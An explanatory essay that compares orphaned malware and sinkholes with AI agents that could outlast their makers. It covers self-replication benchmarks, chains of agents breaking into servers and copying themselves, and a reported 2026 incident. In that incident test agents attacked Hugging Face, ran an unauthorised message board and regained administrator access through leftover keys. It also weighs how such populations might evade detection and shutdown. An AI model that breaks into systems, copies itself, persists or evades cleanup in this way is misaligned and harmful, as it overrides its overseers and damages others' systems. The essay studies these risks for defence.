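Spies have already used an infection that criminals left behind. Criminals used Andromeda mainly to download other malware. It was widespread in the early 2010s and still appears in many industries, according to MITRE ATT&CK's *ANDROMEDA* (2023), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods. In 2017 police arrested a Belarusian man accused of running the Andromeda botnet. In 2021 the malware turned up on refurbished laptops that a British government scheme had given to vulnerable children, according to Computer Weekly's *Russia’s Turla falls back on old malware C2 domains to avoid detection*.

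In January 2023, the security firm Mandiant described the infection of a computer at a Ukrainian organisation. In December 2021, someone there had plugged in a flash drive carrying several old strains of malware and double-clicked a link disguised as a folder. This installed a version of Andromeda that had been circulating since at least March 2013. Some of the domains it contacted had expired, and on 19 January 2022 an unidentified buyer registered one of them.

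For several months, the computer contacted its new controllers with little visible result. On 6 September 2022 they sent it a program that surveyed the machine and its network. Two days later they installed a backdoor and used it to collect documents dating from 2021 onwards. Mandiant thinks a person carried out the theft by hand, because one command contained a typing error they had to correct.

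Mandiant suspects that Turla, a group linked to Russia's security service, the FSB, took over the infection. Turla had used the survey program before, and the methods resembled those of its earlier operations. The evidence that someone took over the infection is stronger than the evidence that it was Turla.

Press accounts make the operation sound larger than the documented case. TechRadar's *Russia hacker group hijacks USB attacks by other criminals* reports that three re-registered domains connected to "hundreds" of infections, all of which gave Turla access to sensitive data. Mandiant found several machines contacting such domains but saw Turla's malware on only one. Turla could have used the others but seems to have chosen not to.

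Turla relied on an infection that was already spreading and picked the victims it wanted. Mandiant's John Hultquist told Computer Weekly that the group was not releasing USB malware of its own. Computer Weekly also writes that Turla spread infected flash drives in Ukraine, but the drive infected this computer before the domain changed owners. Hultquist added that defenders sorting through many alerts are more likely to overlook old, well-known malware, which may give spies a reason to prefer infections that are considered dead.

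The new controllers' servers were online for only a few days at a time, then went offline for weeks. An investigator who checked during one of those gaps would have seen what looked like an abandoned botnet.

### Hacked servers that report to expired domains

Abandoned domains can also expose machines that an intruder is still using. A web shell is a page that an intruder leaves on a hacked web server to control it through a browser. Some people who wrote web shells hid a second backdoor in them to learn where other criminals were using them. watchTowr Labs' *Backdooring Your Backdoors* describes what the security firm saw after paying about $20 each for more than 40 expired domains that such shells contacted.

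More than 4,000 backdoors contacted its server, including one at Nigeria's Federal High Court and others on government sites in China and Bangladesh and at universities in Thailand, China and South Korea. One type of shell accounted for more than 3,900 compromised domains, so most of the exposure came from one lapsed domain name. Some shells also sent the password the intruder had set to keep others out.

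watchTowr Labs only recorded the backdoors' requests and replied with an error page, although The Hacker News' *Expired Domains* (2025) describes the backdoors as hijacked. watchTowr says it could in theory have used the domains to take over the servers. Its ability to do so must have varied, since some shells revealed only their location while others also revealed how to log in.

The shells' authors had abandoned their hidden channel, but other intruders may still have been using the shells on these servers every day. The main type of shell sent its report when someone opened its page in a browser, which suggests that people were still visiting many of them. A few requests came from people testing a shell on their own computers, so the total includes some machines that were not victims.

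### Who keeps the sinkholes running

A sinkhole protects infected machines only as long as somebody renews the domain or keeps renting the address. watchTowr Labs recognised that letting its domains expire would make it as careless as their previous owners. Shadowserver agreed to take over the domains.

Registering 40 domains at $20 each costs about $800. Running the servers, storing the logs and warning owners costs more. In January 2013 the Conficker sinkhole produced about half a gigabyte of logs an hour, or more than 4 terabytes a year. A small company paid for the first Conficker domains itself, and Sekoia bought the PlugX address. Most of the owners who benefit don't know their machines are infected, so they are unlikely to pay. Asghari and colleagues argue that national anti-botnet programmes should support sinkholes over the long term, and perhaps fund them.

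The consequences of a lapse would differ from family to family:

- **PlugX:** The next holder of the address could command every machine that still contacts it.
- **Conficker:** A buyer of lapsed domains would get a list of neglected computers but could not control them without the key. The makers could, if they still have it.
- **Sality:** If the sinkholes stopped answering, infected machines would drop them from their contact lists. Files infected before the takedown still contain older lists, so some machines might find one another again and pass on a new signed command.
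- **WannaCry:** The original version attacks when the kill-switch domain does not respond, so any copies still waiting could begin encrypting files and spreading.

The WannaCry domain needs more reliable upkeep than a sinkhole that only counts infections. When the Conficker sinkhole was down for several weeks, the researchers lost data, but the number of infections was about the same afterwards. If the WannaCry domain failed for even an hour, some copies might start encrypting files, and restoring the domain would not recover those files.

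Such an outbreak would probably be much smaller than the one in 2017, because far fewer computers are still vulnerable and altered copies of the worm have already infected some of those. In 2019, Mackenzie estimated that thousands of computers might still hold the original, and nobody appears to have published a newer estimate.

### Whether to clean a neutralised infection

Internet providers have reasons to leave a neutralised infection alone. Contacting customers costs money, many customers ignore the warning or catch the malware again, and the same staff could be dealing with botnets that criminals are using now. Asghari and colleagues suspect that some providers reasoned this way about Conficker. This reasoning would be sound if the only danger were a stranger taking control, because Conficker's signatures have kept strangers out for years.

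The Delft researchers think it was a mistake because infected machines are likely to have other problems. They also point out that the sinkhole's log contains few false alarms, so a provider can warn a customer with confidence. The 2.4% overlap makes their argument weaker than the 15% suggests, but a long-lasting Conficker infection is still good evidence that updates and antivirus protection have failed.

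Cleaning is more urgent when the malware accepts unsigned commands or keeps doing damage by itself, so the PlugX worm and Sality should come before Conficker. Mozi is harder to rank because strangers cannot command it, but it keeps infecting devices with flaws that anyone can exploit. Defenders can also clean devices remotely if the malware accepts a removal command from them, though SecurityWeek reports that Sekoia left that decision to national authorities because of the legal risks.

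Fixing the vulnerability matters as much as removing the malware. A computer infected with Conficker needs patches installed and updates restored, and a router that no longer gets updates needs replacing. If the owner only deletes the malware, the provider loses the one signal that the machine is vulnerable, and the next attacker can use the same flaw.

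## What an AI agent would need to keep running without its makers

Abandoned malware needs little more than a vulnerable computer that somebody leaves switched on. An AI agent also needs a model to choose its next action, and most models use far more memory and computing power than any worm.

An agent consists of a model and a fairly small program. The program sends the model a description of the task and what has happened so far, and the model returns a next step, such as a search or a command. The program carries out that step, adds the result to the description and sends it back to the model. The program can run on a very cheap computer, and the model can be on another continent, but the agent can do nothing if the program has no access to a model.

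### Four ways an agent could outlast its makers

Many agents use a model that a company runs on its own servers. The company charges for each request and identifies the customer by an API key, a secret string that the agent's program sends with the request. An agent can instead run an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, on a machine its makers own or rent.

Instructions could also outlast the agents that follow them. An agent might read a text telling it to copy that text somewhere other agents will read it, and those agents might do the same. Finally, an owner may forget about a harmless agent, such as one that summarises the news every morning, and leave it running on a server that is still charged to their bank card.

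| Arrangement | What must continue | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that calls a company's model | The model version, a valid key, a paid account, and a computer for the agent's program | The model company, the account holder, or whoever runs the computer |
| Agent with its own open-weight model | A machine with enough memory, its electricity or rent, and usually an internet connection | Whoever controls the machine, its power or its connection |
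| Instructions passed on through stored text | Agents that read the text, follow it, and can write where others will read | The owners of the agents or of the storage; model companies, if they train models to ignore such texts |
| Harmless agent forgotten on a paid server | The server, a working payment method, and access to a model | The owner, the hosting company, the bank, and any model company involved |

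Only the instructions in stored text are designed to copy themselves. Each of the other agents remains a single agent unless somebody, or the agent itself, sets up another copy, so how long it lasts depends on which of its requirements fails first.

### Agents that depend on a company's model

A company can stop an agent that uses its model by canceling the agent's API key or closing the account, even if the company doesn't know where the agent's program runs.

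The company may also stop the agent unintentionally, by retiring the model. Requests to a retired model fail, according to *Model deprecations*, the AI company Anthropic's list of its current and former models. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for public models and emails the customers who use them, but an abandoned agent has nobody to read the email. Going by the dates in their names, the eight public models on the list with retirement dates in 2026 were 12 to 25 months old on retirement, and half were about 13 months or less.

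OpenAI set 11 December 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-5, 16 months after the date in the model's full name. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires a faster shutdown, though it gave three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. DigitalOcean, which offers other companies' models on its own servers, gives 14 days' notice.

These dates are not always final. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they operate, and OpenAI sometimes sells a customer continued access after a shutdown, but somebody has to arrange and pay for that. A program that can switch to a newer model could also keep running after the date, although the switch can cause new errors. For example, Anthropic's newer models reject requests that change the temperature, a setting that controls how much the model varies its answers.

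If a group of abandoned agents all used one model version, most would run normally until that version's retirement date and then stop on the same day, whereas Conficker shrank gradually.

The company could also count such agents much more reliably than investigators can count infected computers, because every request carries a key. But it could not easily tell which ones nobody supervises, since an abandoned agent's requests may look just like those of an agent whose owner reads every result.

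Some malware already depends on AI models. LameHug, which steals documents, gets its commands from an open-weight model through Hugging Face's online service, so the company can cut off its access, just as the owner of a private model could. Paganini (2025), in *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, notes that malware with a built-in API key is fragile because the company that issued the key can revoke it. PromptLock, a ransomware prototype, avoids this weakness by using a local copy of a model.

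Built-in keys also help investigators find such programs. SentinelLABS, the research team of the security firm SentinelOne, searched a year of files on VirusTotal for these keys and found more than 6,000 different ones in over 7,000 files (*LLM-Enabled Malware In the Wild*). Paganini adds that most were leaks in non-malicious software. One malicious program, MalTerminal, prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 to write ransomware. The Hacker News (2025) reports that MalTerminal contacted an OpenAI service deprecated in early November 2023, so the researchers think somebody wrote it before then. They found no evidence that anyone had used it in an attack.

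### How large a model is compared with a worm

A model's parameters are numbers, and a computer has to hold them in memory to run the model at a useful speed. The memory needed is

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter / 8

Developers often publish models with 16 bits per parameter. Users can compress them to 4 bits, which makes them a quarter of the size but somewhat less accurate. For SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, multiplying the number of parameters by 16 bits gives 270 megabytes, close to its published size of 271 megabytes.

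| Program or model | Size |
|---|---|
| Slammer | 376 bytes |
| WannaCry | About 3.7 megabytes |
| SmolLM2, 135 million parameters at 16 bits | 0.27 gigabytes |
| Model with 8 billion parameters at 4 bits | 4 gigabytes |
| Model with 30 billion parameters at 4 bits | 15 gigabytes |
| Model with a trillion parameters at 4 bits | 500 gigabytes |

The model with 30 billion parameters is about 4,000 times the size of WannaCry and 40 million times the size of Slammer. It would not fit in the memory of the machines that still run old worms. A cheap home router may have 128 megabytes of memory, less than a hundredth of what this model needs. The usual version of Windows XP can address only about 4 gigabytes, so even the model with 8 billion parameters would leave no room for Windows. The formula gives a minimum, because a model also needs memory for the text it is working on.

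Old computers would also be very slow. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the computer has to read from memory the parameters that the model uses. Suppose an old PC reads 5 gigabytes a second. A 4-gigabyte model that uses all its parameters for each token could then write at most 1.25 tokens a second, and a 500-token reply would take nearly seven minutes. A graphics card that reads 1,500 gigabytes a second could run the 15-gigabyte model at up to 100 tokens a second and finish the same reply in five seconds. An abandoned agent could still run on a slow computer, but it would be limited in what it could accomplish.

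Size also affects how fast an agent could spread if each new copy needed its own model. At 20 megabits a second, WannaCry transfers in about a second and a half, the 15-gigabyte model in 100 minutes, and the 500-gigabyte model in more than two days. Slower transfers would lower the transmission rate in the reinfection model and give the network's owner more time to notice.

### How long a prepaid balance would last

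If an agent on a rented server earns nothing, it lasts only as long as the balance or payment method behind it. For a server with an hourly price, a prepaid balance lasts

days = balance / (24 × price per hour)

Cloud prices vary between companies and change often, so the table uses assumed round prices that a reader can replace with current ones.

| What the balance pays for | Assumed price | Cost per day | $100 lasts | $1,000 lasts |
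|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small server for the agent's program only | $10 a month | $0.33 | 10 months | 8 years |
| Company's model, one request an hour | $0.02 a request | $0.48 | 7 months | Nearly 6 years |
| Company's model, one request a minute | $0.02 a request | $28.80 | 3.5 days | 5 weeks |
| Server that can run a 15-gigabyte model | $1 an hour | $24 | 4 days | 6 weeks |
| Server that can run a 500-gigabyte model | $20 an hour | $480 | 5 hours | 2 days |

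An agent that uses a company's model also needs the small server for its program. At one request an hour, the model and server together cost 81 cents a day, so $100 lasts about four months. With $1,000, the agent could run for more than three years, but the company would probably have retired the model by then. An agent that made requests much more often would run out of money long before the model was retired.

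If a bank card pays an agent's bills automatically, there is no fixed limit on how long the agent can run. It can continue until the card expires, the bank refuses a payment or the owner notices the charge. An owner is much more likely to notice $720 a month for a server with a graphics processor than $10 for a small one.

Electricity is the main running cost for an agent on its owner's hardware. A computer that draws 500 watts all day uses 12 kilowatt-hours, which at 25 cents per kilowatt-hour costs $3 a day, or about $90 a month. The Mozi malware adds almost nothing to a router owner's electricity bill, because the router would be on anyway.

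### Instructions that pass between agents

The size comparison does not apply to instructions in stored text, because every agent that follows them already has a model that the agent's owner pays for. 500 words of text take up about 3,000 bytes, far less than WannaCry. Like a file infector, the text relies on programs that people keep for their own reasons.

The text may sit unread in a shared document, an old email or an agent's saved notes, and take effect again when an agent reads it. Owners would have to remove every stored copy, just as they would have to remove infected files from a backup. Stopping one agent would not help much if others had already passed the text on.

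Like a worm, the text would die out unless each agent passed it to more than one other on average. An agent can pass it on only if it treats what it reads as instructions and has permission to write where other agents will read. An owner can take away that permission without changing the model. Model companies also replace their models every year or two, and a text that works on one version may have no effect on the next.

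Many servers run similar models, which could help such a text spread. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study of openly accessible AI servers, finds that Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 are the most common open-weight model families however the researchers count them. SentinelLABS warns that one flaw in a common model format could affect many servers at once. A text that one of these models obeys might also affect many servers, but owners give their agents different tasks and permissions, so agents with the same model would not all be equally exposed.

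### A harmless agent that its owner forgot

The forgotten news agent is the easiest of the four to imagine, since it needs no skill at surviving and nobody has a reason to look for it. If it uses a company's model, it will probably stop working within a year or two, when the company retires that model. Its program may keep running and get an error every morning, much as the PlugX worm kept contacting a server that no longer responded. If the agent instead runs a small open-weight model on the same server, the model has no retirement date, and the agent can continue for as long as somebody pays the server bill.

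The owner can find a forgotten agent fairly easily. Anthropic, for example, lets customers download a record of their usage for each key and model. An owner who sees daily requests from a key that no current project uses has probably found a forgotten agent.

An abandoned agent may still be unsafe even if its task is harmless. An agent that reads web pages usually has nothing like Conficker's signature check. If a news site's domain lapses, its next owner could put instructions there and the agent might follow them. An agent that can only write summaries could do much less damage than one that can also send email or spend money.

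### Smaller models and better home computers

Models are becoming more capable without becoming larger. Epoch AI, a research institute, compared models that fit on one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 with the best models of any size. In data up to August 2025, the small models matched the best models from 6 to 12 months earlier. One version of Qwen3 from July 2025, which needs about 15 gigabytes of memory when its weights are stored at 4 bits each, scored 53 on an index of general ability. OpenAI's o1 from December 2024 scored 52.

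The change is even clearer among models that need about 4 gigabytes. Mistral 7B scored 1 on the same index in October 2023, and a DeepSeek model of similar size scored 42 in May 2025. Epoch AI cautions that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so their real abilities may lag further behind. The scores also don't measure whether a model could keep an agent working for months without help.

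The largest open-weight models have come closer to the best private ones. A later comparison by Epoch AI puts them about four months behind on average since January 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) considers two of them, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the same coding and agent tasks as the private models. Models at this level are generally much too large for a home computer, so for now an agent on neglected household hardware would have to use a weaker one.

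If an agent needs only a certain level of ability to keep itself running, a small model that reaches that level would be capable enough, however far it lags behind the best models. Comparing small models with the best ones doesn't show what that level is.

Some newer models can also run on slower computers. The Qwen3 model with about 30 billion parameters uses only about 3 billion of them for each token, so the computer reads about 1.5 gigabytes per token. A PC that reads 5 gigabytes a second could produce about three tokens a second if it had enough memory to hold the whole model.

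Neglected hardware will improve too, but with a long delay. The machines that sustain Conficker were ordinary office computers about twenty years ago. A gaming computer from 2025 that can hold a 15-gigabyte model may be neglected by the late 2030s. A Windows 10 computer with 16 gigabytes of memory can already hold an 8-billion-parameter model. The size comparison applies to machines that are old today, so it will become less reassuring as newer ones age.

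### Neglected servers that already hold a model

Some servers already run models that strangers can use. Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, has no built-in login. If a server's owner makes Ollama reachable from the internet, anyone who finds it can send requests to the model at the owner's expense.

*Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports daily scans for such servers from February 2025 to February 2026. The scans found 152,137 addresses in total, but only 16,059 on the last day. About 26% of the addresses appeared on a single day, while 10.3% appeared on at least 90 days. SentinelLABS, working with Censys, recorded 175,108 hosts over 293 days and identified a lasting core of about 23,000. Both totals are probably too high because, as with infected computers, a machine that changes address can be counted more than once.

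Many owners do not update these servers. For each of five security fixes, Xu and colleagues tracked the addresses that were still running an older version at the start of the comparison. By the end, 30% to 65% of these addresses had disappeared and at most 2.9% had updated, so roughly a third or more were still online without the fix. The 2.9% is a share of all the addresses, including those that disappeared, although the researchers describe it as the maximum among long-lived servers. Among the addresses that remained, the share that updated could have been as high as 8%, which is still very low.

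A server running an old version may still be in daily use, so the version alone does not show that its owner has forgotten it. The most common version over the year dated from 2024. The total number of servers grew, and so did the share running that version or an older one. Servers that nobody touches cannot multiply, so somebody was probably still installing the old software. Some of those servers may be honeypots, since the most common version is the last one before the fix for a well-known flaw and would make good bait.

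Neither study reports how many of the servers have graphics processors. The most common model that Xu and colleagues found was SmolLM2, which is small enough to run on almost any computer and was on about 6,400 servers a day by January 2026. SentinelLABS found models with 8 to 14 billion parameters on 26% of hosts. These models need 4 to 7 gigabytes at 4 bits, the most common level of compression. If the same share of the lasting core has such a model, that is about 6,000 hosts, roughly half as many machines as Mozi infects. Some of those hosts may have only an ordinary processor and run the model very slowly.

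The models on these servers do nothing until someone sends them a request, so the servers are not abandoned agents. The "tools" label on 48% of hosts means that the model can write a request for a tool in the right format. SentinelLABS takes it to mean that the hosts can run code and use other systems, but a separate program has to carry out the model's request, and the scans do not show how many hosts have such a program.

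SentinelLABS is also right that no central action could turn off all of these servers, but Xu and colleagues attribute 46.69% of their observations to ten cloud and hosting companies, which could warn or disconnect their customers. At least 20.7% of the addresses seen on more than 180 days belonged to companies that rent out virtual servers, compared with 3.8% of those seen only once. Many of the longest-lasting servers therefore still depend on somebody paying rent, even if that person has forgotten what it is for.

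## What tests and incidents show about AI agents left unattended

An AI model that can copy itself to a new machine may still fail to start a lasting population. The copy also has to make further copies, and some of them have to be running months later. There is good evidence that models can copy themselves once, little evidence that those copies can make further copies, and almost no evidence that any would survive for months.

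### Copying once

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published a benchmark called RepliBench in 2025. It divides self-replication into 20 families of tasks in four areas: obtaining money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights (its parameters), installing the model on a new machine, and keeping access to that machine. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company. Each task is tested separately, so a model can score well without producing a copy of itself.

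*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families when it had ten tries at each task. Ten tries is a generous allowance, because a model that succeeds in only 7% of attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by the summer of 2025. The leading models were good at obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install a model on a new machine and keep access to it, the skills an abandoned agent would need most. An agent with a 60% chance of success at each of four steps would complete all four only 13% of the time. AISI thought the models it had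 tested were unlikely to replicate in real conditions.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from October, calls the evidence on autonomous replication speculative and conflicting. It counts a 2025 experiment by Pan and colleagues, in which an open-weight model copied itself to a second machine in 70% of trials, as weak evidence that models can replicate, and RepliBench as weak evidence that they cannot. These results conflict less than they seem, because Pan and colleagues gave their model direct access to the second machine, whereas RepliBench also tested whether models could obtain the resources they needed. AISI's RepliBench scores also kept rising after the first results.

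Air and colleagues at Palisade Research combined breaking in and copying in one test. They gave an agent the name of a server with a deliberate flaw and told it to break in and install a working copy of a model there, along with the program that turns the model into an agent. A run succeeded if the copied model answered requests.

| Model doing the copying | Model copied | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
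|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 29 of 40 (72%) |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 12 of 82 (15%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Itself | 9 of 47 (19%) | 9 of 124 (7%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 16 of 48 (33%) | 16 of 59 (27%) |

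The paper emphasises the rates without refusals, which are the right figures for what a model is able to do. The last column is the better guide to whether a population could grow, because a copy that refuses to attack the next server makes no further copies.

The 81% for Claude Opus 4.6 is its success rate at installing an open-weight Qwen model, because an agent using a private model cannot copy that model's weights. Any further copying would have depended on Qwen, which was much less successful. Air and colleagues say that Qwen3.6-27B matches GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 had to transfer a much larger model.

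### Copying repeatedly

To test chains, Air and colleagues saved the successful copies and used them to attack the next server. Leaving out refusals, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs against the first server, 9% against the second and 6% against the third. The servers had different flaws, so this fall doesn't show that copies get worse with each generation. Refusal rates varied even more, from 62% of runs against the first server to none against the second and 78% against the third.

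In a separate demonstration, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a server in Canada, and did not intervene again. It copied itself to a server in the United States, that copy spread to Finland, and the next one spread to India. The three steps took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers ended the experiment while the last copy was still working. This is good evidence that a chain of copies can continue without human help, but one completed chain isn't enough to estimate how often chains succeed.

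The researchers also removed most of the obstacles a real agent would meet. They chose the target servers, gave each one a suitable graphics processor, and left out defences such as intrusion detection. They think the main obstacle to self-replication on the internet is probably finding such servers, and they did not test whether an agent could do that by itself.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test that comes closer to persistence. An automated process periodically scales down the services running on a group of machines, and the researchers check whether an agent facing this threat replicates itself. The threat is milder than a real cleanup, because the process frees resources on a schedule and doesn't search for the agent.

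An agent must also attempt to copy itself, and the evidence on whether models do this varies with the situation. AISI has seen no model try to replicate spontaneously. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when they had access to a group of machines and were under operational pressure. Both findings can be true, since copying itself may help an agent with a task even if no one asks it to.

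### After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open-weight models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

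Many of the agents stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 UTC on 12 July. METR thinks an outside process killed them, because they had not discussed running out of budget at that time. Hugging Face locked out the others on 13 July. Some of these agents noticed that their access had failed and waited for it to return.

The agents had also put a small script on Hugging Face's servers, according to OpenAI's technical report. It checked for new commands every five seconds without needing an AI model. If the script had kept running after the agents stopped, it would have been ordinary orphaned malware. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company removed the attacker's foothold and rebuilt the compromised machines.

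OpenAI's own systems took longer to clean. On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in storage, and used them to regain administrator access. Most of the agents involved in the attack had stopped a week earlier. On 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

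By 23 July, staff had reported that everything running on the research model's family was shut down. They then found one more version with a small amount of traffic and shut it down on 29 July, about six days after the company thought it had finished. The traffic may have come from an ordinary research job, so this is evidence that the inventory was incomplete, not that an agent was trying to survive.

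These accounts don't indicate that any agents kept running elsewhere after the cleanup. But METR's investigation covered events only up to 13 July, so the evidence about the aftermath comes from the two companies themselves. OpenAI also had an advantage over the defenders against Conficker because it controlled both the models and the machines that ran them.

### Messages that outlasted their writers

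Messages could outlast the agents that wrote them. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note on an internal server that supplied software packages, asking other agents for a file it could not reach. Agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own. An OpenAI team saw some of this activity in late May. On 27 June, staff investigating an alert linked the activity to an evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it.

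This first message board lasted nearly eight weeks, until the agents' heavy use crashed the server on 4 July. OpenAI replaced the board with an empty one two days later.

Agents were exchanging messages on the new server by 17:00 UTC on 8 July, about 20 hours after the first of the restarted runs that METR examined. None of the first board's messages had survived. OpenAI notes that it trained the research model while that board existed, so the model may have learned to look for one. METR's transcripts support a simpler explanation for the main board, that the agent that founded it came up with the idea itself over about seven hours, although training could still have made the idea more likely. Deleting the messages did not prevent new agents in the same situation from starting another board.

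The second board also let projects continue when individual agents stopped. After about ten hours, the agent that founded it handed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger remaining budget. Other agents agreed to maintain each other's files, and METR thinks they did this in case one of them crashed or exited.

Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted. The number rose to about 1,200 as OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July. The board drew in agents from these evaluations but did not create them, so its growth depended on OpenAI launching more, much as Mozi's growth depends on people connecting vulnerable routers. Activity dropped sharply once most of the agents had stopped.

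Habits also spread among agents on the board. One agent created a personal mailbox on 9 July, but nobody used it. Another agent had the same idea on 10 July, and others copied it within a day. METR counted more than 19,000 messages that used mailboxes by 13 July. The agents had no written instructions to copy the habit and seem to have adopted it because it was useful.

Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Cohen and colleagues in which a prompt spread itself between AI applications that look up stored documents. The experiment is evidence that such text can spread, but not that it can last for months.

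### The case that a population could last

In 2024, METR described what it called the rogue replication threat model, in which AI agents acquire resources, multiply and evade shutdown. PulseAugur's *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, a machine-written summary, says METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down hidden groups of such agents. But METR gave low priority to a specific test threshold for this threat and chose to focus on general abilities such as adaptation.

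A later METR assessment covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, a machine-made rendering of the assessment, METR found that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but that their means were limited. Starting a rogue deployment inside a company is much easier than keeping it running once the company starts looking for it.

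Speed is one reason to think a population could last. Air and colleagues found that each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, and they cite a median of ten days for organisations to detect an intruder. Suppose a copy attacks one suitable server an hour and succeeds 6% of the time. It would produce a new copy about every 17 hours on average, or about 14 in ten days. If it refused as often as Qwen did against the third server, it would still produce about three. Both totals are above one, so the population would grow.

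One objection is that suitable servers are rare. If only one in a hundred of the servers an agent attacks has both an easy flaw and a large enough graphics processor, the number falls from 14 to 0.14 and the population dies out. An agent could improve its odds by searching for good targets before attacking, but Air and colleagues did not test this. Their estimate of the speed is good, but it is of little use for predicting growth on the real internet until somebody measures how quickly an agent can find targets.

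A second argument is that an agent can adapt. Conficker's network attack depended on one flaw, but the agents in the three-step chain found and used a different flaw on each server. A population of agents could therefore find new victims even after defenders fixed the first flaw it used, which no worm described so far could do.

That ability also makes the agents less reliable. Every copy of WannaCry's most common version did the same thing, but a copied model may refuse the task, run out of room for its working notes or set up its successor badly. Defenders can also use AI models to find and fix flaws. Adaptation is still the best reason to expect that a population of AI agents might avoid Conficker's slow decline, if it survived its first few weeks.

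Air and colleagues also argue that a dispersed population would have no single off switch. Each open-weight copy can run on its own, so shutting down one machine leaves the others running. Mozi's infected devices likewise survived an attempt to shut down the whole botnet. But there are far fewer machines with large graphics processors than cheap routers, and a few cloud companies own many of them. Defenders might not need a single off switch if a few dozen companies each searched their own machines for copies.

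### The case against it

The main obstacle to a self-supporting population is money. Air and colleagues estimate that renting a server for the two smaller models that succeeded costs $1 to $2 an hour. At $1.50 an hour, one copy would cost about $13,000 a year, so the money Sality's clipboard program took in a year would pay for only one and a half copies. The models in AISI's tests were good at obtaining money, but those tests were simplified, and an agent would have to earn enough to cover its rent every month.

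An agent that breaks into servers doesn't need to pay for them, which is a good answer to the argument from cost. The copies in Air and colleagues' experiment all ran on machines that the agents had taken over or the researchers had supplied. But taking over servers makes the population of agents easier to notice, because somebody else is paying for the computing power.

Copying a model also produces obvious signs. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes, and running it keeps graphics processors busy. Air and colleagues reply that organisations working with AI transfer large models all the time, and that their agents used several different methods, so a defender could not search for a single pattern. This is a convincing reason to think that automated alarms would miss the agents, but a less convincing reason to think that owners would. A router's owner sees no loss from a Mozi infection,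 but the owner of an expensive graphics processor will probably want to use it, and could then notice that it is busy. Agents would therefore last longest on servers that somebody still pays for but has forgotten.

Agents are also vulnerable because they depend on model and hosting companies, which can cut them off. But a provider has to know about the problem before it can act. In the attack on Hugging Face, the agents had been using another company's cloud service through a customer's account since 9 July. That company locked them out only after Hugging Face contacted it on 13 July.

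An open-weight model keeps working as long as the hardware does, but its knowledge of software becomes outdated, and defenders will have newer models. Copies could replace their model with a newer one. Claude Opus 4.6 has already installed a different model in most of its runs, and some agents downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine. But the new model would have to accept the old instructions, or the copying would stop.

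Refusals are only partly reassuring. Agents that refuse to copy themselves leave no descendants, so if willingness to copy were inherited, willing agents would make up a growing share of the population. Identical copies of one model would not differ in willingness, but agents that changed their instructions or replaced their models could. The spread of WannaCry's harmless variants suggests that agents that do little besides copy themselves might also do well.

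The objections are currently stronger for agents that need large graphics processors than for agents that can run on ordinary computers. Air and colleagues say their smaller models make self-replication possible on consumer hardware, although they ran these models on data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory. If a model that fits on a home computer could reliably find victims and copy itself, the arguments from cost and visibility would both be much weaker.

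### What would count as the first orphaned AI population

A forgotten agent that runs for years on one paid server is unattended, but it isn't a population. A group of agents that spreads for a weekend while its makers watch isn't orphaned. The first orphaned AI population would have to meet four conditions:

- **No operator for six months.** Nobody has sent it commands, updated it or knowingly paid for it during that time, as far as investigators can tell from the checks they use on botnets.
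- **New copies.** In the past 30 days, copies have appeared on machines that had none before.
- **Later generations.** At least some of the new copies come from agents that were themselves created after the operator left.
- **Several owners.** Copies are running on at least ten machines with different owners, so that one person cannot end the population by closing an account.

The exact numbers are a matter of judgement. Six months is long enough for most organisations to detect an intruder and for many small prepaid balances to run out. It is also about 1,600 times as long as the chain that Air and colleagues observed. If a new operator took control, the six months would start again.

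Investigators should track instructions as well as model weights, because a population of agents might replace its model and continue the same task. They should count machines rather than running programs, because a restarted program can look like a new copy, as happens with Mozi. For text that spreads between agents, they would count a new copy when another owner's agent began passing the text on.

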